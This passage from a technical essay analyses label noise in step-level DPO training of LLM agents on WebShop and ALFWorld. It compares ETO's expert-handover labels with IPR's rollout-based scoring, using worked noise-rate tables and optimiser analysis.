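Both clicks in the step 2 pair lead to the same product page. If the agent remembers the option there one time in three, each click has an expected reward of ⅓ × 1.0 + ⅔ × 0.5 = 0.67. The observed gap of 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 therefore doesn't come from the clicks. The expert's better performance after the click accounts for 0.33 of it, and the agent's bad luck accounts for the other 0.17.

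Luck alone would mislabel some pairs even in a fair comparison. Suppose the same agent succeeds 80% of the time after a good action and 60% of the time after a weaker one, and the reward is 0 or 1. With one rollout of each, the good action wins 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.4), the weaker one wins 12% of the time (0.2 × 0.6), and the rest are ties. Among the pairs with a winner, 27% are mislabeled.

More rollouts from the agent's action would average out the luck, but removing the head start requires the same policy to continue from both actions. Xiong and colleagues have a fixed copy of the SFT agent finish the episode after the expert's action and after the agent's. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) uses one expert model to finish the episode after every alternative action. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*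 (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the agent's failed run, substitutes an expert's action at one step and lets the agent finish, so the agent continues from both actions.

The head start also makes the labels one-sided. If the expert's run scored 1.0, the agent's action can only tie or lose, however good it is, and it ties only if the agent completes the rest of the task flawlessly.

On WebShop the bias sometimes favors the agent instead, because some expert runs are imperfect. Suppose an instruction specifies two attributes, one option and a price limit, each worth 0.25. An expert who searches well and finds the right product but forgets to select the option scores 0.75. If the agent takes over at step 1, types an equally good search and later selects the option, it scores 1.0. The agent's search is then labeled preferred and the expert's rejected, because of an option selected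 two pages later.

Early steps are the most likely to be mislabeled because more actions follow them, and those actions also affect the final reward. At the expert's last step, there may be no later actions. If the expert and the agent both click "buy", or one buys and the other submits the wrong product, the reward measures only the action being labeled. The problem grows with the length of the task. If an agent always makes its first error at step 51, no matter how early it takes over from the expert, it produces 50 false labels before the first correct one.

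Such repetition is plausible. Song and colleagues tested their agents at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. If an agent also explores at temperature 0, rerunning it from the same point gives the same continuation, and a mistake it habitually makes late in the task lowers the reward of every rollout that reaches that point.

### Same action, different words

Often the two actions in a pair are equally good. Pernot and Retault define a routine state as one where the final reward has the same distribution whichever of its likely actions the agent takes. In their example, a coding agent that has decided to investigate a test failure can run the whole test suite, run only the failing test or read a saved log, and its chance of fixing the bug stays about the same. They believe most turns in real episodes are routine, but they tested their theory in an artificial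 environment and note that nobody has measured the share in real language-model agents.

In many pairs, the two sides may execute the same action. Each action includes its thought, so two steps that click the same button after different reasoning form a valid pair. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the best available indication of how common this is. It sampled 32 responses at each of 64 decision points from an agent's ALFWorld episodes and split the points into two groups by the agent's uncertainty. Two responses led to different executed actions 18% of the time in the less certain group and 10% in the more certain group.

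That agent had been through long reinforcement learning and succeeded in about 96% of tasks, so its actions probably varied less than an SFT agent's would. The experiment also compared the agent with itself, and an expert may well choose different actions. Even so, the figures suggest that a large share of step-level pairs could differ only in wording.

Training on such a pair does harm. The update raises the probability of the expert's thought and the click that follows it, and lowers the probability of the agent's thought and the click that follows that. In the hair-treatment example, the agent noted that the product fitted the budget and deserved a closer look, then opened its page. The update makes the agent less likely to have that thought, and less likely to open the page when it does.

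Pernot and Retault prove that, under their assumptions, noise from routine steps averages to zero in online training. The proof requires the actions in good and bad runs to come from the same policy. In ETO's pairs, the preferred text mostly comes from expert runs, whose thoughts GPT-4 wrote, and the rejected text mostly comes from the agent. Training therefore pushes the agent toward the expert's wording and rarely away from it. Trajectory-level pairs have this bias too, but when the expert's run is perfect, the rejected run always contains a real mistake in addition to the difference in wording.

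Later methods filter out these cases. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) samples four candidate actions from the current agent at each step of an expert run. It removes any candidate equivalent to the expert's action, such as a call to the same tool with the same arguments, and skips the step if none remain. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* similarly requires an alternative to differ from the original in its executable action, not just in the surrounding text.

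These filters catch identical actions but not different actions that work equally well, such as running the full test suite instead of the failing test. Li and colleagues use a stricter filter, keeping a step only if replacing the agent's action turned a failure into a success. This left 16% of the steps in their trajectories for training. The choice of action also mattered in some of the other 84%, which were dropped because the agent failed to make use of a better action or because the model that pre-selected the steps overlooked them.

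Song and colleagues' appendix does not describe a filter for identical actions. The guide to their released code explains how to build trajectory-level pairs and format the DPO data, but it does not cover the step-wise variant.

### Ties remove the harmless cases

Song and colleagues drop every pair of whole trajectories with equal rewards. They do not say whether they did the same for single actions, though that would be the natural choice.

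When the agent's action at step t is as good as the expert's, the rule drops the pair if the agent then finishes the task perfectly, because the rewards are equal. If the agent fails after step t, the pair stays. Every remaining pair of equally good actions therefore has a label without any basis. Keeping the ties would not help, because someone would have to pick a winner arbitrarily.

Dropping ties also removes some informative pairs. An agent that opens the wrong product page, goes back and buys the right item still scores 1.0, the same as one that goes straight to the right page. The pair is dropped as a tie, although training on it could have taught the agent to avoid the wrong page.

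### How many labels are wrong?

Song and colleagues suspected that their estimates of action quality were inaccurate, but they did not measure the error. The figures below estimate the noise rate, which is the share of pairs whose label is reversed or has no basis. These figures are calculated from simple assumptions, not from their experimental results.

Suppose the expert's run scored 1.0, and let q be the probability that the agent gets a perfect score after an action as good as the expert's. Such an action ties with the expert's with probability q and gets the label "worse" with probability 1 − q. On WebShop's test tasks, the SFT agent scored perfectly in 33% of episodes. If q is about 0.33 at the first step, about two thirds of equally good first actions get the label "worse". Later in the run, q is higher because the expert has already completed more of the task.

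The noise rate also depends on how often the agent's action is as good as the expert's. Call this share s. Assume that every other action by the agent really is worse and always lowers the final reward, so that its label is correct, and that ties drop out. Then

noise rate = s(1 − q) / [s(1 − q) + (1 − s)]

| Chance of a perfect finish (q) | s = 30% | s = 50% | s = 70% | s = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
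| 0.33 | 22% | 40% | 61% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 33% | 54% | 82% |
| 0.7 | 11% | 23% | 41% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 9% | 19% | 47% |

The noise rate can therefore take almost any value, depending on s. But some combinations in the table are unrealistic, because an agent that usually acts soundly also usually finishes well.

A slightly richer model ties them together. Suppose that expert runs have five steps, close to WebShop's average, and that the agent acts soundly at each step with probability 0.8, regardless of what came before. It then gets through all five steps in 0.8⁵ = 33% of episodes, matching the SFT agent's success rate. A single unsound action always costs some reward. For 1,000 tasks, the handovers produce these pairs:

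| Agent takes over at | Ties, dropped | Correct labels | Baseless labels | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 328 | 200 | 472 | 70% |
| Step 2 | 410 | 200 | 390 | 66% |
| Step 3 | 512 | 200 | 288 | 59% |
| Step 4 | 640 | 200 | 160 | 44% |
| Step 5 | 800 | 200 | 0 | 0% |

For example, when the agent takes over at step 2, it acts soundly there in 800 of the 1,000 tasks. In 410 of those, it also gets through steps 3 to 5 and ties with the expert. In the other 390, it makes a mistake later, so its sound action at step 2 gets the label "worse". At the first step, 472 of the 800 sound actions, or 59%, get this label. That is a little below the overall failure rate of 67% because the overall rate also counts episodes in which the first action was wrong.

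Across all five steps, about 1,310 of the 2,310 pairs are baseless, a noise rate of 57%. No label is strictly reversed, because the agent's action is never better than the expert's in this model.

The weakest input to the 57% noise rate is the agent's success rate, which comes from test tasks. The pairs come from training tasks, which the agent has already seen during SFT and probably does better on. Allowing for this changes the estimate little. If the agent acts soundly 90% of the time and succeeds in 59% of episodes, the number of pairs falls to about 1,310, but the noise rate rises to 62%. A better agent ruins fewer sound actions with later mistakes, but it also makes fewer real mistakes for the pairs to correct.

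Episode length matters more. If an episode has ten steps and the agent has a 95% chance of choosing a sound action at each, it succeeds in 60% of episodes, about as often as the SFT agent does on ALFWorld's familiar tasks. The noise rate is then 79%.

Assuming that every mistake is fatal raises the estimated noise rate. In ALFWorld, an agent that opens the wrong drawer can open another. If the WebShop agent recovers from half of its mistakes, a one-third success rate implies that it makes an unsound choice at 40% of steps instead of 20%. More of the "worse" labels are then correct, and the noise rate drops to 43%.

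Imperfect expert runs have the opposite effect. If the expert scored 0.75, a perfect finish by the agent no longer ties, so it also produces a pair that marks the agent's action as preferred, even if the two actions were equally good. All these figures include pairs with identical text as noise, although such pairs have no effect on training.

On WebShop, Xiong and colleagues checked their labels against a hand-written rule that scores the page each action leads to, and up to 82% agreed. To produce the labels, they had the same agent continue from both actions, usually several times, and counted a pair only if the average rewards differed by more than 0.35. This is fairer than comparing a single rollout with the reward of an expert's complete run, which would probably have produced labels that agreed with the rule less often.

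## Why noisy action pairs made training collapse

Song and colleagues raised a WebShop agent's average reward from 63.1 to 67.4 by training it on pairs of whole trajectories. When they instead trained the same agent on pairs of single actions, with the same settings, its average reward fell to 8.3, less than half the model's score before any fine-tuning. They suspected that too many actions had been mislabeled because the labels were based on final rewards. That is plausible, but heavily mislabeled data often does much less damage to chat models. The kind of labeling error, the similarity of the two actions and the size of the updates probably matter too.

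### The WebShop comparison

All the agents below start from the same SFT version of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The mixture combines both kinds of pairs.

| Training after SFT | Learning rate | β | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 63.1 |
| Trajectory pairs | 1e-6 | 0.1 | 67.4 |
| Step pairs | 1e-6 | 0.1 | 8.3 |
| Step pairs | 1e-7 | 0.5 | 62.8 |
| Mixture | 1e-6 | 0.1 | 64.3 |

With a tenth of the learning rate and five times the β, training on step pairs barely changed the agent's performance. It scored 0.3 points less than the SFT agent it started from.

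The test set has 200 tasks. About a third of the SFT agent's episodes were perfect and the rest averaged 45, so an average near 63 has a standard error between 1.8 and 3.4 points. The differences among 62.8, 63.1 and 64.3 are too small to be meaningful. The fall to 8.3 is far too large to be explained by which tasks were in the test set.

The collapse could still be partly due to an unlucky training run. Song and colleagues made this comparison on one benchmark with one model, and they report no repeat runs with different random seeds. The results of preference training can vary a lot between seeds. *Agentic-DPO* includes three runs of ETO's trajectory-level method with a 9-billion-parameter model on τ-bench retail, a customer-service benchmark. The average success rate was 20.9%, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points. The standard deviation was only about 2 points for the smaller models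 in the same experiment.

Song and colleagues don't describe what the failed agent did. It scored 8.3, and WebShop rewards only purchases. If its purchases were about as good as the SFT agent's imperfect ones, it bought something in fewer than one episode in five. It may therefore have lost the ability to finish an episode, for example by writing actions that the shop doesn't recognise. Song and colleagues hint at this when they say the gentler settings were needed to maintain the agent's basic capabilities. *Agentic-DPO* reports a clear case of such a breakdown. When its step-level training skipped the initial SFT stage, the software that reads the agent's actions rejected all of them, and accuracy was 0.0%.

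Song and colleagues suggest that mislabeled actions may have caused the collapse, but they did not test this, for instance by repeating the training with better labels.

The mixture of trajectory and step pairs complicates this explanation. The agent trained on it scored 64.3, even though the step pairs had the same kind of noisy labels and the learning rate and β were those at which step pairs alone had made training collapse. Noisy step labels at these settings are therefore not enough to cause a collapse. The trajectory pairs must have counteracted them somehow or diluted them, but Song and colleagues do not give the proportions, so it is hard to say which.

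### What β does to a wrong label

Suppose the same comparison occurs many times in the training data, and a share ε of its labels point the wrong way. The average DPO loss for this comparison is

loss = − (1 − ε) · log σ(β · m) − ε · log σ(−β · m)

where m is the margin. The correct labels push the margin up with a force of β · (1 − ε) · σ(−β · m), while the wrong ones push it down with a force of β · ε · σ(β · m). The forces balance when σ(β · m) = 1 − ε, which gives

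best margin = log((1 − ε)/ε) / β

| Wrong labels (ε) | Best margin at β = 0.1 | Best margin at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29.4 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 22.0 | 4.4 |
| 20% | 13.9 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| 40% | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

A margin is a difference of logarithms, so these numbers represent large changes in the odds. With 20% wrong labels and β = 0.1, training settles where the odds between the two actions differ from the reference policy's by a factor of about a million. With β = 0.5, the factor is 16, because a higher β makes the agent respond less to the same evidence.

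The table also shows that more noise leads to a smaller margin. Random errors should therefore keep the agent closer to the reference. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in a model that writes film reviews. Flipping 10% or 30% of the labels at random made the model drift away from its reference more slowly over one pass through the data. The model also earned less reward, as expected.

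However, this balance exists only if the same comparison appears more than once. Most histories in ETO's step-level data probably occur once, since each consists of a particular instruction, search and page. If the label on such a pair is wrong, no correct label on the same pair counteracts it, and the margin grows as long as training continues. The loss's gradient with respect to the margin falls to a tenth of its initial size at a margin of 29.4 when β is 0.1, and at 5.9 when β is 0.5.

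A single label is also too little evidence to expose the error. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) considers a judge who knows the true strength of a preference and must decide whether one reported label is right or reversed. If both are equally likely beforehand, the best possible judge errs with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the true margin multiplied by β. This probability is under 2% for a strong preference with d = 4 and rises to 50% when the two actions are equally good.

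Errors can still partly average out when every history is unique, because the model uses the same weights for every pair and opposite errors on similar pairs partly cancel. Whether this protection lasts depends on the number of passes through the data. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) rely on an earlier finding that neural networks first learn general patterns and only later fit individual mislabeled examples. Wu and colleagues used one pass to measure the drift, whereas Song and colleagues trained for three.

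### Flipped labels in chat models

Several groups have deliberately flipped labels in data for chat models and then trained with ordinary DPO. The table below shows the percentage of the time that a language-model judge preferred the resulting model's answers, for different shares of flipped labels. The rows use different opponents, so the percentages are comparable only within a row.

| Experiment | Opponent | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
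|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, UltraFeedback | DPO with clean labels | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | |
| Xu and colleagues, UltraFeedback | SFT model | 67.0 | 60.1 | 56.4 | 64.7 | 64.4 |
| Xu and colleagues, HH_Golden | SFT model | 87.0 | 34.1 | 30.0 | 21.1 | 26.9 |
| Wu and colleagues, Anthropic HH | preferred answer in the data | 54.4 | | | | 49.0 |

Flipped labels most often reduce performance gradually. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model three times at each noise level, and its win rate fell steadily by about 15 points as the share of flipped labels rose to 30%. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, flipping 40% of the labels lowered performance by five points. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports an even milder decline. Its model, which wrote plans for everyday tasks, won 83.0%, 81.5% and 79.6%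 of comparisons with 10%, 20% and 30% of labels flipped. The SFT model it started from won 47.7%, so DPO was still a large improvement with 30% of labels wrong.

Theory also suggests that random label flips cause a gradual decline until the labels are nearly worthless. In *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), flips multiply a bound on the estimation error by roughly 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the fraction of labels flipped. The factor is 1.25 at 10% noise, 1.7 at 20% and 5 at 40%. At 50% it becomes infinite because the labels no longer carry information.

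Yet training on uninformative labels does not necessarily make a model worse. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter chat model in three rounds, with new answers and labels in each. They used β = 0.1, as ETO did on WebShop, and a learning rate of 5e-7. They measured the win rate against the SFT model, so 50% means no change.

| Flipped labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
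|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 |

With completely random labels, the model stayed level with SFT after one round and was barely worse after three. Even when 70% of the labels were wrong, so that training mostly rewarded the worse answer, the win rate fell by less than a point in the first round. The damage then accumulated, partly because each round's model became the reference for the next. Fu and Xue trained on 12,000 pairs per round in batches of eight, or 1,500 updates per round, which was not light training compared with ETO's. The estimated noise rate for ETO's step labels, from the simple five-step model of WebShop, was also around 50%. If those errors behaved like random flips, the expected score would be near 63.

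HH_Golden is the exception. When Xu and colleagues flipped just 10% of its labels, the trained model's win rate against the SFT model dropped from 87% to 34%. The trained model still ranked 93.5% of the test pairs correctly, so it had learned which answers were better, but it wrote worse ones itself. On UltraFeedback with 40% of the labels flipped, the trained model's ranking accuracy was 51.9%, hardly better than guessing, yet its answers beat the SFT model's 64% of the time.

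The noise rate alone therefore doesn't reliably predict the damage. Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse on HH_Golden to the clearly different distributions of its preferred and rejected answers. The answers are easy to tell apart by style, and the model overfits to that difference. ETO's step pairs have a similar difference between the expert's text and the agent's.

### Errors that all point the same way

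In most of these experiments, the errors were random, but ETO's step labels are one-sided because the agent's action can never be ranked above that of an expert whose run was perfect.

If two actions are equally good, a fair labeling procedure would prefer each of them half the time. Then ε is 50%, the formula gives a best margin of zero, and training on the pair has no lasting effect. But if the expert's action wins whenever there is a winner, the labels agree with each other perfectly. These labels have no basis, but they affect the loss in the same way as strong evidence would, so ε is effectively zero and there is no finite best margin.

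Labeling errors also move the learned preference away from the true one. In a simulation, Luo and colleagues generated comparisons from a known preference and flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels. The average angle between the true preference and the one DPO learned was 0.38 when the flips were random and 0.59 when they depended on an irrelevant feature. With correct labels, the angle was about 0.15 in both set-ups, so the difference came from the pattern of the errors.

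The irrelevant feature in ETO's data would be who wrote the text. Learning the expert's style is harmless in itself, but lowering the probability of the agent's own text is harmful because, after SFT, that text contains most of what the agent knows about shopping, including the correct format for a click.

However, training on trajectory pairs also lowers the probability of much of the correct text the agent wrote, and the agent still improved. Some difference between trajectory-level and step-level training other than the labels must therefore help explain the collapse.

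### One action carries the whole margin

One such difference is the amount of text behind each margin. The DPO loss treats a margin of 10 in the same way whether it comes from two whole runs or two single actions. On WebShop, an expert run has about five actions. Assume that the agent's run is as long and that the changes in log-probability are spread evenly. The following is a rough calculation of scale, using the margin at which the push has fallen to a tenth of its initial strength:

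| Pair | β | Margin | Actions sharing it | Change per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | 0.1 | 29.4 | 10 | 2.9 |
| Step | 0.1 | 29.4 | 2 | 14.7 |
| Step | 0.5 | 5.9 | 2 | 2.9 |

A change of 2.9 makes an action about 19 times more or less probable, while a change of 14.7 corresponds to a factor of more than two million. With the settings for trajectories, a step pair therefore keeps affecting training until the probabilities of its two actions have changed far more than a trajectory pair would change those of any of its ten. A fivefold increase in β cancels the difference. Song and colleagues used that increase but do not say how they arrived at it.

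The factor of two million is less dramatic than it sounds because it applies to a whole action, which includes a thought and may contain 50 tokens. Spread evenly over 50 tokens, it makes each one about 25% less probable, compared with 6% for a change of 2.9. But a few tokens will usually account for most of the change, such as the first word where the two thoughts differ.

The calculation also fits badly with ETO's setting for ALFWorld. Song and colleagues used β = 0.5 for whole trajectories there, although expert runs average ten actions. If the number of actions were the main consideration, β should have been lower for ALFWorld than for WebShop. ALFWorld's all-or-nothing rewards may have required a higher β, or Song and colleagues may have picked the value that scored best.

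A high β also holds back useful changes. Wu and colleagues trained models on poor data during SFT and then ran DPO with correctly labeled pairs. The worse the SFT data, the lower the best β, since a model with a bad reference has to move further from it. But a lower β did not restore the performance of a model trained with 40% of its labels flipped. An SFT agent that often buys without choosing an option is a flawed reference, so a β high enough to make step pairs safe may also preserve this habit.

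### When both actions become less likely

The margin can also grow while both actions become less probable. Suppose the preferred action starts with a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one with −38, and training lowers them to −46 and −58. The preferred action has fallen by 6 and the rejected one by 20, so the margin is 14, almost the best margin for 20% noise at β = 0.1. The preferred action is now about 400 times less probable than before training. The lost probability has gone to other text, which may be good, bad or unreadable.

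Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They showed that it can happen even when the labels are correct and the texts are short. In their smallest experiment, they trained each model on a single prompt with two possible one-word answers. Training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03.

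Their explanation is based on how a language model represents each word in its vocabulary as a vector. Words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors, so an update that lowers the probability of "No" tends to lower that of "Never" too, and vice versa. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" leaves a difference that may have little to do with refusing, and the words whose vectors match this difference gain probability.

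For longer texts, Razin and colleagues derived a score for the similarity of the two answers as the model represents them. Let P be the sum of the model's internal vectors over all positions in the preferred answer, and R the corresponding sum for the rejected answer. Then

similarity score = P · R − P · P

When Razin and colleagues trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, the preferred answers lost more probability in the higher-scoring groups. In the lowest-scoring groups, the preferred answers became more probable, as intended. Pal and colleagues, who proposed a modified loss function called DPO-Positive, had earlier attributed the drop to pairs whose answers differ by only a few edits. Razin and colleagues tested this explanation and found that the number of edits did not predict the drop.

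Their largest experiment resembles ETO's step pairs in an important way. To make chat models refuse unsafe requests more often, they sampled two answers to each request and preferred refusals to compliance. The models already refused most of the time, and in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. In those pairs, a separate reward model chose the preferred answer. After DPO, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for the smaller Gemma-2B-IT.

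Picking the winners at random led to similar results, so training on pairs of refusals made refusing less likely whichever refusal the label favoured. Training on pairs of agent steps that open the same product page after different thoughts could likewise make the agent less likely to open product pages. These are also the pairs whose ETO labels have no basis, so it is hard to separate the effect of a bad label from the effect of similarity between the steps.

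Razin and colleagues also found that additional training pairs can increase the displacement, and so can contradictions, where the preferred answer to one prompt is the rejected answer to another. These findings suggest that step-level data may be especially vulnerable. ETO's step-level data has more pairs than its trajectory-level data, and it contains routine contradictions because "buy now" is preferred in some pairs and rejected in others.

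Still, displacement alone does not explain why training failed at only one level, because displacement is common in ordinary DPO. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both preferred and rejected answers became much less probable after DPO, even on test data. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO improves general-purpose chat models, so the displacement must often be harmless.

The similarity score does not clearly show that step pairs are more at risk either. Two actions after the same history should have similar internal vectors, which raises the score. But the score also tends to be high when the rejected text is longer than the preferred one, so trajectory pairs in which the failed agent rambles would tend to score high too. Calculating the score for both kinds of ETO pairs requires only one pass of the model through the data and would show which level is more at risk. Recording the preferred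 action's probability during training would be a more direct check, but Song and colleagues do not report it.

*Agentic-DPO* suggests what happens when the labels are cleaner. It filters out equivalent actions and always prefers the expert's, without consulting a final reward. On a tool-use benchmark, step-level DPO on its own lowered a 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 83.4% after SFT to 72.5%, and a 4-billion-parameter model's from 72.4% to 62.5%. Both models ended up above their SFT scores only when the training loss also included an SFT term. So step-level DPO can do harm even without ETO's labels, although a loss of about 10 points is much smaller than one of 55. The comparison is loose because the models, tasks and settings all differ.

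### The learning rate and the number of updates

The remaining suspect is the amount of training. Song and colleagues used AdamW, a standard optimiser that adjusts the size of each update. For every weight in the model, AdamW keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares. It then changes the weight by roughly

change = learning rate × average gradient / √(average squared gradient)

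If all the gradients become five times as large, the numerator and denominator of AdamW's update both grow fivefold, so the update stays the same size. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 raises each pair's initial weight from 0.05 to 0.25, but AdamW cancels most of that increase, so β has little effect on how fast the agent changes at the start of training. β matters later, once margins have grown enough for some pairs to lose their influence. The learning rate, by contrast, scales every update from the beginning.

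This may also resolve a disagreement about β. Fu and Xue warn that a large β can carry a model too far from its reference, whereas the usual view is that it keeps the model close. With plain gradient descent, they would be right about the first few updates, because the gradient is proportional to β. With AdamW, which they also used, this effect should be small, and a high β should mainly restrain the model later in training.

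Each AdamW update changes a weight by at most about the learning rate, so the most any weight can move is roughly the learning rate times the number of updates. The estimates below assume that no pairs drop out as ties and that the learning rate stays constant.

| Training | Updates | Learning rate | Rough limit on movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO's initial SFT | 90 | 1e-5 | 9e-4 |
| Trajectory pairs, one round | 180 | 1e-6 | 1.8e-4 |
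| Step pairs, original settings | 890 | 1e-6 | 8.9e-4 |
| Step pairs, gentler settings | 890 | 1e-7 | 0.9e-4 |
| Fu and Xue, one round | 1,500 | 5e-7 | 7.5e-4 |

The step-level figures cover the full set of about 9,500 pairs. Dropping ties would reduce the numbers for both levels. In the five-step model of WebShop, about 4,500 step pairs and 1,300 trajectory pairs would remain, so step-level training would still make 3.4 times as many updates.

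With the original settings, step-level training could move the weights about five times as far as a round of trajectory-level training. This was probably part of the problem. Settings that work for 180 updates may not suit 890, so using the same learning rate for both did not make the comparison as fair as it looks. But the distance alone can't explain the collapse. ETO's SFT stage could move the weights just as far, and it greatly improved the agent. Fu and Xue's chat model could move almost as far when trained on random labels, and its performance ended up where it started. The direction of the updates must have mattered too, and one-sided labels push many updates in the same wrong direction.

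The gentler settings may have achieved nothing because they trained the agent too little to help or harm it. By the same estimates, they allowed about half as much movement as one round of trajectory pairs, and the agent that scored 67.4 had two rounds. If too little training was the cause, the score of 62.8 is almost no evidence of whether the step labels contained anything useful.

Song and colleagues changed the learning rate and β together, so their results do not show which change prevented the collapse. If the cause was overly large updates, a learning rate of 1e-7 should prevent it even with β still at 0.1. If the cause was single actions drifting too far, raising β to 0.5 should help even at the original learning rate. *Agentic-DPO* at least shows that step pairs do not need a high β. It used 0.008, reduced further for longer actions, and relied on the SFT term to keep the agent stable.

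## Estimating action quality with repeated rollouts and other signals

ETO's step labels compare a run that an expert finished with one that the agent finished. A fairer test would let the same agent finish the episode several times after each action and compare the average rewards. Xiong and colleagues use this test in Iterative step-level Process Refinement (IPR). It removes the expert's advantage and reduces the effect of luck, but it requires many more episodes. Later methods get their step labels from other signals, such as a reference solution that the agent never sees.

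### How IPR scores an action

1. Fine-tune the model on expert trajectories and keep a frozen copy of the resulting agent as the scorer.
2. Replay the first t − 1 actions of an expert run. Let the agent choose its own action at step t and play to the end at temperature 0.
3. Return to the point just after the expert's action at step t and let the scorer finish the episode five times at temperature 1, so that its choices vary. The average of the five final rewards is the action's score. Do the same after the agent's action. An action that ends the episode simply gets the final reward as its score.
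4. Keep the pair only if it passes two tests. The agent's action must score lower than the expert's by more than a threshold, and the agent's own run from stage 2 must also have earned a lower final reward than the expert's run. The threshold is 0.5 on ALFWorld, 0.1 on InterCode-SQL and 0.01 on WebShop.
5. Train on the pairs and repeat the cycle with the improved agent.

(The printed formula starts the rollouts from the history before step t. Taken literally, it would give both actions the same score, so this is presumably a slip in the notation.)

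The scorer continues from both actions, so the expert's better play no longer affects the comparison. Averaging five rollouts reduces the random error by a factor of √5.

In the hair-treatment example, the expert and the agent open the same product page at step 2 after different thoughts. If, as before, the agent selects the option one time in three, ETO labels its click as worse in 67% of cases, although the two clicks are equally good. Under IPR, the agent's click gets the lower average by chance about 37% of the time. The second test also requires the agent's own run to have missed the option, which leaves about 25%. With a threshold of 0.35 instead of 0.01, less than 1% would remain.

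A rollout score measures how useful an action is to a particular agent. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labels that estimate a step's contribution to the final result, as rollout scores do, from labels that record whether the step is correct in itself. The two can differ, because a clumsy search gets a high score if the agent always recovers from it, and an excellent search gets a low score if the agent can't use the results. In IPR, the scorer also stays at the level of the SFT agent while the trained agent improves, so in later rounds the scores measure how useful an action would be to a weaker agent than the one being trained.

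### The pair covers the rest of the episode

IPR uses its scores to choose pairs but trains on suffix pairs, so a scoring error does less harm than it would with single-action pairs. Because the second test requires the agent's continuation to have earned less than the expert's, the two continuations are always in the right order. If IPR wrongly scores the agent's click at step 2 as a mistake, the comparison only starts one step too early.

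In effect, IPR uses rollouts to choose where a comparison begins. Its higher scores than ETO are therefore weak evidence that five rollouts would give labels clean enough for training on single actions, especially since IPR also trains on whole trajectories and includes an SFT term.

The procedure shares another weakness with ETO, which is that the remaining labelling errors all favour the expert. It only selects steps where the agent did worse than the expert, so the agent's text is never preferred. A pair is dropped when chance favours the agent's action but may be kept when chance favours the expert's.

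### How much luck remains after five rollouts

If an environment gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the scorer succeeds half the time after a given action, the reward from a single rollout has a standard deviation of 0.5. The average of five rollouts has a standard error of 0.5/√5 = 0.22, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.22 × √2 = 0.32. ALFWorld's threshold of 0.5 is about 1.6 times that last standard error.

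The table shows how often a pair passes the first test in two invented cases. In one, both actions lead to success half the time. In the other, the agent's mistake lowers the chance of success from 80% to 40%. With five rollouts, the averages can differ only in steps of 0.2.

| Threshold | Smallest gap that passes | Equal actions that pass | Real mistakes that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 38% | 86% |
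| 0.35 | 0.4 | 17% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 5% | 38% |

A high threshold removes most of the false alarms, but it also discards most mistakes of this size. The share of false alarms among the remaining pairs depends on how often the agent errs. If real mistakes and equal actions are equally common, about 13% of the pairs that pass a threshold of 0.5 are false alarms. If equal actions are four times as common as real mistakes, the share rises to 37%, or to 64% with a threshold of 0.01. The second test lowers these figures somewhat.

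The standard error of the difference falls slowly as rollouts are added, and lowering it from 0.32 to 0.1 would take 50 rollouts after each action. Gao and colleagues therefore object that step-level estimates are too variable when there are few rollouts, and they score several consecutive actions together instead.

Graded rewards reduce the problem. In the hair-treatment example, the reward is either 0.5 or 1.0, so a single rollout has a standard deviation of 0.24 and the difference between two averages has a standard error of 0.15. This standard error is still fifteen times the threshold for WebShop.

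A threshold can also apply to the ratio of two success rates. Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026), in *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, use this approach for maths, science and logic problems, where a step is a passage of reasoning and there is no outside environment. They estimate the chance of a correct answer from eight rollouts per step and keep a pair only if the logarithms of the two estimates differ by more than 0.4. This means the better step must be at least about 1.5 times as likely to lead to a correct answer. A pair with chances of 30% and 15% passes this test, but a pair with 90% and 70% does not. The rule suits hard problems, where even a good step rarely leads to success, but on those problems a difference due to chance can also easily pass. If the estimates are plain success rates, a pair with one success in eight and none in eight passes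 by a wide margin.

### Checking the labels on WebShop

To check their labels on WebShop, Xiong and colleagues borrowed a rule that extends the shop's scoring formula to earlier pages. A page of search results gets the score of the best product on it. A product page gets the score the product would have with its best combination of options. The order page gets the score of the item the agent has selected.

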